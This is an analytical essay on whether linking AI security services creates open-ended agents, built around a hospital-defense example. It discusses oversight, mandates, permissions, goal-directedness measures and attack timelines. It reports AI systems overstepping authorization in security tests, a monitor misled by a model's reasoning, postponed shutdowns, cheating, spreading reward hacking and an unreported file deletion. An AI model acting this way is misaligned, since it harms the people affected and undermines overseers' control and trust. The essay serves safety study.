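Shah's best reason for preferring the two-part system is that a person can read the plan before the executor starts, or compare it with a model that predicts what people would approve of. A single opaque agent provides no plan to inspect. Shah added that if such an agent had a long-term goal, it would also resist attempts to correct that goal. In the hospital, anyone who read the third plan would notice the postponed shutdown and could remove it before the executor acted, whereas an activity log would show it only afterward.

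This works only if people can still read the plan. Dai imagined a developer in a hurry who takes a planner designed to explain its plans to people and retrains it to write instructions for machines to use directly. Someone might do this because the retrained planner would probably be faster and slightly better.

A readable plan can still be vague. For example, a reviewer who approves the step "contain the intruder by whatever means the situation requires" has approved almost any action. Plans for responding to a live attack are likely to include such steps because nobody knows what the attacker will do next. The alternative is to write a new plan after every few actions, but then the reviewer sees only the next few actions and never the whole response.

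Repeated attempts weaken inspection too. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful plans. If the planner rewords a harmful plan after each rejection, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is about 64%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because any search that continues until something passes will tend to find harmful plans the reviewer misses. A rejection should therefore stop the search or change the request, and the hospital should count rejections.

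Dividing the review among departments would let through a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination, just as four separate defenses let through the caller's attack. The finance office would check the step that touches payments, the facilities manager would check the step that touches the cooling, and each would find it minor. Unless somebody reads the whole plan, a system that closes a cross-domain gap in detection will therefore have one in oversight.

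### Why tools tend to become agents

The disagreement over whether people would keep such safeguards is older than Drexler's report. In 2012, according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Holden Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He thought a generally capable tool was possible and should be the default picture of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that building such a tool would be far from trivial, and it was not obvious that developers would or should take that route.

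Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the argument from incentives. He uses "tool" for a system that only classifies, predicts or advises, while people approve and carry out every action. He argues that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than systems that act for themselves and learn how to learn. His reason, which sounds extreme, is that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. The hospital example already includes one such case, because a fusion system that chooses well where to look next will produce better estimates than one that takes whatever data arrive.

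Shah answered that agents would not be the only systems to benefit from better thinking, since separate services can improve other services. He still agreed with the general direction of Gwern's argument, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services where possible. A later reply, from the age of chatbots, held that nearly all of the computation goes into a large static predictor, and that developers then add a thin layer to turn it into something that acts. On that view, a tool is more a part of an agent than a competitor to it. The reply fairly describes where the intelligence came from at the time, but it is not very reassuring, because the open-ended goal would enter through the thin layer, which takes few resources to add.

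The combined system could come to pursue an open-ended goal without anyone wanting an uncontrolled agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Ngo describes the same pressure inside an organization, where there is no business reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution of it. The narrow systems then consolidate into one, which may receive a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

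In the hospital, the pressure would look like ordinary good management. Suppose the planner makes 200 recommendations a month, each takes ten minutes to review, and staff reject two. Dropping the reviews would save about 33 hours a month. The two rejected recommendations might have locked out a nurse looking up a dose, but managers discussing the budget will hear about the hours saved.

Shah thought that people could stay involved without much delay, much as drivers follow a map application's directions but still notice when a road is closed. Ngo replied that this amounts to letting the AI do as it likes while a person stands ready to stop it. He compared the arrangement to a board of directors, which has real power over its chief executive but doesn't usually know what the executive does from day to day.

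### Why defense is a hard case

Unlike a translation, the hospital's security work has no natural end. Dividing the work into incidents helps, but somebody still has to decide when each incident is over. That is hard because an intruder who has only stopped acting looks much like one who has left.

Opponents also enlarge the task by finding new routes of attack. After the caller's attack, the hospital would want to monitor the help desk's phone line. After the contractor's attack, it would want to see into the cooling company's maintenance system, and the next attacker might come through the company that supplies the payroll software. A difficult text doesn't expand a translator's job in this way. If the combined defense is assigned to stop attacks on the hospital, its task already includes all these extensions, and the attackers in effect decide how far it reaches. A defense assigned to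 watch only a fixed list of systems will miss the next route until people add it.

The discussion of Drexler's report considered a similar case, AI police. Shah observed that monitoring surveillance data for rule-breaking is a bounded task that people are already automating. The objection was that some threats would evade the monitoring, and that dealing with them might take an agent. Shah again proposed decomposition, hoping that "be the police" breaks down into smaller jobs that no longer look like the work of an agent. Locking an account and calling a supplier are jobs of that kind. Working out that the contractor links a warm storeroom to an invoice is harder to specify in advance, which is why the hospital needed a planner.

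Drexler's picture of a world protected by security services assumes that defenders will have time to prepare before dangerous agents exist. Dai saw no reason to expect this, because anyone with access to the same services could join them into an agent as soon as they were available. If he is right, defenders will face such agents early and will feel pressure to build their own.

Finally, a defense has to protect itself against tampering, so its specification includes two of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, self-preservation and keeping one's present goals. A defense might be designed to resist being switched off, which would be an obvious fault in a translation program. On most days, a faulty defense would behave identically to a working one.

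### Instrumental goals as somebody's job

Section 19 of Drexler's report gives an account of instrumental goals that fits this problem better than his translation example does. He accepts that all five of Bostrom's goals would appear in a world of AI services, as "tropisms" (like a plant's growth toward light) and as services that people deliberately order. A self-driving car avoids crashing because its makers built it to, whereas missiles aren't built to preserve themselves. Companies and researchers improve technology through many separate projects, each with its own goal. AI systems gain resources mostly by being worth paying for, although fraud and theft would also work.

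He points out that all of these goals are already at work in the global economy, which is intelligent in a diffuse way but has no will of its own. He thinks it is a mistake to infer from a system's overall tendency toward more resources that the system as a whole is an agent that wants them.

The hospital could apply this by giving each instrumental goal to a different service. One service checks that nobody has altered the defenses' software and follows the owners' orders on upgrades and shutdowns. The purchasing office decides whether to buy more computing power. A development team, perhaps using AI, improves the detection rules between incidents and releases a new version on a set date. The planner that responds to attacks does none of this. Its machine may be well protected, but the planner has no part in protecting it, so a plan that postpones a shutdown is outside its job as well as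 undesirable.

Drexler's comparison to an economy is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because an economy can do great damage without a will. If the hospital's services all tended to collect more data about the staff, the hospital would end up with far too much of it, even if no agent wanted the data. But this would be easier to fix than it would be with an agent, because the hospital can cut one service's access without the others trying to restore it, as long as nobody has asked them to keep the whole system effective.

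Separating the jobs also makes the defenses somewhat less efficient. The component that has just fought off an attack has the best information about which extra log would have helped, but under this arrangement it can only file a request. This is a version of Ngo's argument about competitiveness. The lost efficiency seems acceptable for a hospital, where the request can wait until the next day, but it would be harder to accept for a defense that has to redesign itself in the middle of an attack.

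### Expiring mandates, budgets and separate authority

Drexler says practical tasks are either naturally bounded or easy for people to bound. Defense has no natural boundary, so the hospital would have to impose one. The simplest is an expiring mandate, which gives the combined system a set of powers to handle one named incident for, say, one hour. When the hour ends, the powers lapse unless someone outside the system renews them.

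A time limit on the goal matters because gathering power usually takes effort first and brings benefits later. Suppose that obtaining administrator rights on every machine takes 20 minutes and saves one minute per hour afterward. Recovering the time spent would take 20 hours. A system scored only on the current hour would lose about 19 minutes by obtaining the rights, while one with no time limit would eventually gain.

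Renewal can undo this. If each mandate has a probability *r* of renewal, the average number of hours the system runs is

1 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 99%, the average run is 100 hours. If the system's training rewarded it for results across renewals, the administrator rights would now save 100 minutes in exchange for 20. The system would also gain from anything that made renewal more likely, because raising *r* from 99% to 99.5% doubles the expected run to 200 hours. It would therefore benefit from looking indispensable, perhaps by never quite declaring an incident closed. The expiry date on paper would be the same in both cases. The system's incentives depend on whether its score stops at the expiry, and whether the people who renew the mandate rely on evidence other than the system's own reports.

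A time limit alone also does little to constrain fast software. Ngo asked Shah whether a service with a bounded goal would seize extra resources if it could and if they helped. Shah said that it would, and that the hope was that no service could seize and use very much within the time allowed. But a program that can open thousands of connections a minute can do far more in an hour than a hospital committee can. The mandate therefore also needs to limit such things as how many accounts the system may lock and how many machines it may touch.

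An attacker can exploit a budget by using it up. If the limit is 20 locked accounts an hour, he can trigger 20 false alarms and then begin the real attack. The hospital can reserve part of the budget for the most serious cases or let a person extend it, but the system should not be able to extend it by itself, because it could then exceed the limit whenever the task seemed to require it.

The remaining safeguard is to authorize each action separately. The planner has no permissions of its own, and the executor receives permission for one step at a time, such as locking a particular account until six o'clock. A plan that includes taking administrator rights then fails at that step unless someone grants them, even if every reviewer overlooked it. This is more dependable than trusting the planner's scoring, because it works regardless of the planner's goal. Steps that look harmless individually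 can still do damage together, so whoever grants the permissions needs to see the whole plan.

With these limits, the combined system handles a series of separate incidents, and the people who open and close them remain responsible for the open-ended goal of keeping the hospital safe. That division breaks down if the system can open its own incidents, renew its own mandate or carry private notes from one incident to the next. Each of these features would be convenient, so people might add them without seeing that as a decision to build a general agent.

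The table applies the three-property test to each part of integration, and the last column gives the bounded version of the goal and the change that would make it open-ended. No part needs to combine broad knowledge, broad action and an open-ended goal. All three are most likely to occur together when a single component, acting under a standing request, makes the joint choice and carries it out.

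| Part | Knowledge | Action | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Broad, since it links records from every domain | None, or narrow if it directs sensors | Bounded if it makes the best estimate from the reports so far; open-ended if its score covers future accuracy |
| Intent inference | Broad, and more so against inventive attackers | None while it only watches; some if it uses probes | Bounded if it ranks possible motives and stops; open-ended if it can always seek more information |
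| Joint choice | Broad for novel attacks; a playbook needs little | None directly, though its output can direct every domain | Bounded if it plans for one named incident; open-ended if a loop keeps asking it to keep the hospital safe |
| Execution | Narrow, since each defense needs to know only its own controls | Broad in total, narrow for each defense | Bounded if it carries out one authorized step; open-ended if it can rewrite the plan or extend its own authority |

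## What systems built from AI agents have shown

When researchers argued about AI services in 2019, a fraud detector and a network monitor were usually different programs trained on different data. In 2026, companies often build a specialized defense by giving a general language model instructions, tools and permissions. The hospital's four defenses could therefore be four copies of one model. The payments copy would be told to look for fraud and could read the finance system. The building copy would be told to look after the equipment and could switch the cooling on and off.

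### One model in four roles

Every copy already has broad knowledge. The payments copy can explain how refrigeration works and could interpret a thermostat log if given one. Only its access and assigned goal make it specialized, and both are easy to change. Drexler expected developers to fill a gap between services by building another service. With copies of one model, an administrator can instead give the payments copy access to the building controls. That takes a minute and requires no training, but it moves the system a step closer to being a general agent.

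Permissions limit an agent more reliably than its assigned goal does, because ordinary software enforces them and blocks a forbidden command however good the agent's reasons sound. The goal is text, and the model has to judge what it covers.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes. Suppose every copy misses the same 5% of attacks, whatever its instructions are, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. A single copy then misses 14.5% of attacks. Three copies that all check every case would together miss about 5.1%, and ten copies would still miss about 5%. Three unrelated models that each missed 14.5%, with independent errors, would together miss only 0.3%.

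### The patchwork hypothesis

Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a single model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes another possibility, "patchwork AGI", in which a network of agents reaches that level together while every agent in it falls short.

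For example, a group of AI agents can produce a financial report even if none of them could do so alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyze trends. A coordinating agent assigns these tasks and assembles the report.

For this to extend to general capability, the agents need complementary skills or tools and a way to find one another and pass work along. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, meet the second need. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves, because they make agents easier to connect. Linking every pair among 20 products takes 190 custom connections, but if all 20 follow one standard, each needs only one adapter. General capability arrives later if connecting agents stays difficult, because the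 network stays sparse. If connecting them becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

The change could be gradual, or come suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator, since agents could borrow or buy skills directly from one another. People could also be part of the patchwork. If the agents set the objectives and give people only narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The technician whom the hospital's planner sends to the storeroom would have such a job.

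There might be no clear point at which such a system comes into existence. The paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. The hospital's linked defenses would only partly show the first sign. Together they can recognize the contractor attack, which no single defense could, but that is only one kind of problem.

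The proposed safeguards have four layers: rules for the market where agents deal with one another, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. For example, each agent would register a role, and software would set its access based on that role. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous. Barriers between parts of the market would force requests through a slow, monitored gateway.

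Those barriers are a problem for a hospital, because separation between domains let the caller in. A gateway could serve both purposes if it passed reports freely and slowed only commands. The layers also protect reliably only if their failures are "largely uncorrelated", which is hard to achieve when the agents and their monitors run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues list shared models as an advantage for coordination, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, but this similarity also makes copies less useful as checks on one another.

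The paper argues for all of this but reports no experiments, and it describes its framework as applying to large future networks, not present ones. Communication standards and teams of agents that divide up work already exist, but neither shows that general capability will emerge from them. Liao and colleagues also derive their case for routed specialists from assumptions. The hospital's agents are copies with different prompts, and *From AGI to ASI* calls it an open question how far such a group can become more intelligent than its members.

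One premise is also out of date. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours, but single models now handle much longer ones. If each defense is already a broad model with few permissions, linking the defenses mostly adds access and, to a lesser extent, skill. General capability would not by itself give the network an open-ended goal. Tomašev and colleagues say groups of agents may have motives that differ from their members', as corporations can. Checking that would require a way to measure goals.

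### Measuring goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can credit a system with a goal when doing so helps predict its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a formula. The tester chooses a possible goal and works out how systems with that goal would act at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. The tester then finds the level that best predicts what the real system did. The score is

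average of [ln(*p*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the best prediction gave to the action the system took, and *n* is the number of available actions. A score of 0 means predictions based on the goal are no better than random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

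The hospital could test a defense for the goal of staying switched on. Suppose the defense can either accept or postpone each maintenance shutdown.

| Shutdowns postponed | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Half | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The basic score is the same whether a system consistently pursues a goal or consistently avoids it, so a perfectly obedient defense gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that separates the two. Most hospitals would want to know if a defense postponed half of its shutdowns, but such a defense scores 0 even on the signed version.

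The measure also depends on testers thinking of the right goal. A defense that was quietly collecting data about the staff could pass every test about shutdowns. The method also requires trying other behaviors in the same environment, so a hospital couldn't calculate the score from its logs alone. In the paper's experiments, which used a simulated grid of 40 squares, the score for the assigned goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying.

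According to one theorem in the paper, a system that can affect next week only by changing tomorrow's state must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. Testers checking for open-ended, long-range goals therefore don't have to wait a year to find signs of them. But a high goal-directedness score for tomorrow's state doesn't prove that a system has such a goal, since a system with a one-day task could get the same score.

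A behavioral test by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asks how much of its ability a model actually uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

To estimate what each model could achieve, the researchers first tested it on the separate skills a task required. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 18 cm but builds a tower of 17 cm, it scores two thirds, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over a random choice.

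Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 didn't make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Newer models may well be more thorough. A low score on such a test would worry a hospital because the defense might stop investigating too soon. But a model could score very well by breaking a rule to reach its target, so a high score wouldn't show that the defense respects limits.

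Neither paper applied its measure to a group. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a search for goal-related information inside the model, but it too studies a single agent navigating a grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* why goal-directedness is hard to measure in groups. If two mice are after the same cheese, predicting the first requires a model of the second, which requires a model of the first. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They also argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the tester describes the goal. A mouse's goal could be described as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or no longer being hungry. The objection is fair, but a relative measure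 would still help the hospital. If the defenses postponed more shutdowns after an engineer linked them than before, that would be worth investigating under almost any description of their goal.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a framework for assessing when several language-model agents act as if they were one agent with a coherent goal. It suggests detecting goals that belong to the group by combining the framework with measures for individual agents, but this is only a proposal so far.

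### Whether groups act as a unit

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes experiments in which ten copies of one model played a guessing game. Each agent named a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the group overshoots, so some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs. For example, with a target of 60, ten guesses of 5 are too low, but if every agent then moves up to 7, the total is 70.

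Riedl tested for a joint effect by comparing two kinds of information:

synergy = what the group's current error reveals about its next error − the sum of what each agent's guess reveals about it

A positive result means that the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do separately. Riedl also shuffled the records, for instance by mixing up which agent had made which guess, to test whether the pattern depended on particular agents having particular roles.

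Groups given plain instructions showed some synergy over time, but their members coordinated poorly. Giving each agent a personality made the agents consistently different from one another. They complemented one another in pursuing the target only when the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do. Riedl calls a group of this last kind an integrated, goal-directed unit.

One added instruction therefore changed how a group of copies behaved, and a security vendor might easily add the same one. The hospital's network and payments defenses did worst when one blocked and the other watched. An obvious remedy is to tell each defense to consider what the other is about to do, which could make them act more like one system even if nobody connects their software.

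In these games, though, the experimenter set the goal, and the game ended once the group hit the target. Riedl's groups became better at pursuing that goal together but gave no sign of developing another. Larger groups also did worse. In preliminary trials, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had little more than a third of the odds of a group of three. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that capable agents can each serve their own user well and still produce a poor result for everyone. Linked defenses may be more likely to interfere with one another than to merge.

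### Whether bounded assignments stay bounded

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. The task thus had a definite end point but no stated limit on how to reach it, much like the goal of making 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example.

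In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record with stronger signs that real systems were involved. The model acknowledged more possible harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

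Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This finding is useful to hospitals because they can state plainly what they have authorized. Such statements are still a weaker safeguard than permissions, given how Mythos 5 treated the evidence it had.

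Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination with other agents. The models gained unauthorized access, but only as a step toward finishing the task. Shah had conceded to Ngo that bounded services would do this, but expected time limits to contain it. These runs, however, lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

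Such cases appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. But when it recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Incidents may therefore be rare as much because the situation seldom arose as because the models avoid harmful actions. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rate in a real system could be lower.

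The models were also running without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products. This kind of behavior can also happen without an accidental connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

The September assessment also reports that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When other copies of Mythos 5 received the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. Some shared blind spots evidently come from the context rather than the model. A hospital that uses one copy of a model to check another should therefore give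 the checker the evidence without the first copy's reasoning.

Smaller violations are more common. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that all five models it studied cheated in security tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterward, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside a task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. The counts are minimums because an automated monitor checked for violations and may have missed some.

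The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers more ordinary work and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and then finished without reporting the deletion.

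| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates carried over to a planner with 200 assignments a month, the hospital could expect one or two violations a month from the first model and about 37 from Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The rates might not carry over, because they depend on which scenarios the testers wrote. The difference between models is more informative, since every model faced the same test. It suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable and depends heavily on the choice of model.

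*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that minor cheating is a warning about more serious settings. That may be true, but a clean record in tests is limited reassurance, because Anthropic's checks before release did not predict misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's.

### From single agents to linked defenses

This evidence weakens the case for keeping the hospital's defenses separate. In Anthropic's incidents, one agent working alone on a finite task went far outside its assignment. Separation limits what a defense can reach, but doesn't guarantee it will stay within its task. If integration comes with broader permissions, a defense that makes the same misjudgment can affect more systems.

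Tests of one agent can't show how the others would respond. The building defense might notice that the payments defense had gone too far and raise an alarm, or it might do the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and cheating meant passing an automated check without properly doing the task.

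Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

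The hospital can't estimate a team's conduct by combining scores such as Gray Swan's, because one lapse changes the odds of the next. If each agent pursues its own finite task and copies a shortcut from the record, the whole team's behavior will shift in the same direction, even without a group goal. The team could then look to an observer a lot like a single agent with a plan.

Vaid's agents were trying to pass automated checks, and agents might behave differently in a live attack. But security teams also have checks that can encourage the same shortcuts, such as an hourly target for closing alerts. If the payments defense closed alerts without investigating them and logged this in the shared picture, the other three could learn the trick from the entry, even if it were marked "rejected". Staff need a record of such lapses, but they can keep it in a log that the defenses can't read.

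## How fast attacks move and how fast people can decide

A person can stay in charge of the hospital's combined defense only if they can decide before the damage is done. Published figures for the time available range from seconds to weeks, partly because attacks differ and partly because researchers measure the time between different events.

### Network intrusions

The best figures come from companies that investigate break-ins. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) summarizes 661 cases that the security company Sophos handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents that Unit 42, a team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated in 2025. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, in the same year. The shortest times come from a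 press release by CrowdStrike (2026), another security company.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder gets in | Intruder moves to another machine | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Intruder gets in | Intruder reaches the central directory of accounts | Median 3.4 hours | Help Net Security |
| Intruder gets in | Data theft | Median two days, fastest quarter within 72 minutes | Unit 42 |
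| Malicious activity begins | Defenders detect it | Median three days | Help Net Security |
| Malicious activity begins | Defenders detect it | Median 14 days | Mandiant |

The figures in the last two rows depend as much on the defenders as on the attackers. Sophos's median may be shorter because its cases include customers it was already monitoring, while Mandiant investigated many espionage cases, which had a median of 122 days. CrowdStrike's measurement ends before most victims have lost anything.

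Time to data theft is the most useful of these measures because nobody can reliably take back a stolen file. In Unit 42's cases, the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 285 minutes in 2024 and within 72 minutes in 2025. But Unit 42 joins a case only after the victim's security team has called for help, so its figures leave out attacks that victims stopped by themselves.

### Automated campaigns

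AI has shortened individual steps more than whole attacks. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack, an AI agent diagnosed a failed administrator login, fixed the problem and tried again within 31 seconds, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *jadepuffer anatomy of the first autonomous agentic ransomware campaign*. But CyberScoop reports that the agent did not carry out every step of the attack.

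In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agent was inside the company's systems for about two and a half of those days.

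Whole attacks are getting faster too. In Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, agents did in under 10 hours what the investigators thought would take human teams about two weeks. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a lone attacker who took 72 hours to carry out an attack that would normally take weeks.

The most detailed timings are in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude model against roughly 30 organizations. At its peak the campaign made several requests a second. Yet in one example the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operators spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, the AI took two to six hours to extract a database, and the operators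 spent five to 20 minutes on review and approval.

The attackers kept an approval step of their own. It slowed them very little, since dropping a five-minute review from a two-hour job saves about 4% of the time. They also needed it, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Defenders are in a worse position because an attacker can pause his operation to review it, but the hospital can't pause the attack to do its own review.

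### Payments, missiles and disease

Some payments leave less time to respond than an intrusion does, and others leave more. European Union rules require banks to deliver an instant euro transfer within ten seconds, which is too little time for a person to review it. British rules let a bank delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Stolen money can also sometimes be recovered after it is sent. The FBI's recovery team reported freezing 66% of the money at stake in the cases it took on in 2024, though that rate doesn't cover thefts that victims reported too late or never reported.

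Missile defense has the firmest deadlines because distance and speed set them. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a short-range one takes a few minutes. In 2003, the crew of one Patriot air-defense battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Biological threats can take weeks to develop. In past outbreaks, people infected with smallpox usually felt well for one to two weeks. For anthrax, American planners aim to get antibiotics to a city's whole population within 48 hours of deciding to do so. A long incubation period helps only if somebody knows about the release. Without a sensor or a warning, the first sign may be patients arriving at the hospital, after part of the time for treatment has passed.

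### The slowest necessary step

An attack that crosses domains can't finish before its slowest necessary step does. If the steps have to happen in order, the total time is their sum, and speeding up the quick ones saves little time.

The hospital's caller changed the supplier's bank details at 3:12 PM. If the next payment run is at nine the following morning, he has to wait 17 hours and 48 minutes for his money. If he had spent an hour exploring the network first and AI could have cut that to a minute, he would have saved 59 minutes out of nearly 19 hours, or about 5%. He turned off the cooling for the medicines at 3:40 PM, and they spoil by eight that evening, four hours and 20 minutes later. No software can make a storeroom warm up faster once the cooling is off.

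The staff don't get all of that time to think:

time to decide = time until irreversible harm − time until detection − time the response needs

Suppose a technician needs 40 minutes to restart the cooling. If the shared picture links the events at 3:45, the staff have three hours and 35 minutes to decide, until 7:20. If nobody notices until a temperature alarm goes off at seven, they have 20 minutes. The attack is equally fast in both cases. Fusing information, which needs no open-ended goal, is therefore one of the better ways to keep people making the decisions.

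### When the slow step doesn't help

The argument fails if the attacker has finished the slow part before anyone is looking. Criminal groups increasingly divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the extortion. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group doesn't necessarily use its access immediately, but it can begin whenever it likes because the first group has often already installed the second group's tools.

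The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The intruders spent most of a year inside three electricity companies, then struck all three within half an hour and cut off about 225,000 customers. The operators couldn't use those months to respond because they didn't know about the intrusion.

The slow step also has to be one the attacker can't avoid. If the hospital's finance system can send instant transfers, the caller doesn't need the morning payment run, and his wait drops from 17 hours to ten seconds. An attacker can also do harm earlier in the sequence. If he copies patient records on his way to the finance system, he has done lasting damage long before any money moves.

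Sometimes there is enough time to respond to an attack, but nobody is at work to do it. In the Sophos cases, 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts happened outside business hours. A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it, so attackers who struck at random times would produce nearly the same figure for theft. But if a hospital's security staff go home at five, nobody is there to respond to an evening attack, whether or not the attacker planned the timing.

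### Reaction time and the number of decisions

People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but understanding an alert takes minutes because someone has to read it, check whose account it is and consider other explanations. No amount of training will let an analyst do that in the 27 seconds of CrowdStrike's fastest case, so protection against steps that quick has to be in place already. In the ten-hour attack Unit 42 reported, the intruder tried to plant hidden access in files that set up the victim's cloud systems, and a fixed rule protecting those files blocked the attempt without a human decision.

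The number of decisions can also overwhelm people, even when each decision could wait an hour. Suppose the hospital's defenses propose 1,200 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each one. That is 2,400 minutes of work every hour, which would fully occupy 40 reviewers. Staffing those 40 positions around the clock would take 168 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays, and they would have no spare time to clear the backlog from any burst of activity.

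If software approves the routine actions and passes on only 1%, one person has 12 actions an hour to review, which takes 24 minutes. When the actions arrive at random, each waits about 40 seconds on average before review starts. One person can handle this load, but not if an attacker triples it. Reviewing 36 actions takes 72 minutes, so the backlog grows by six actions every hour.

But the software now determines which actions that person sees. Suppose six of the 1,200 actions are harmful and the software sends five of them to the reviewer. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only those five, because the sixth never appears in the queue. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions he sees would stop 75% of all the harmful actions.

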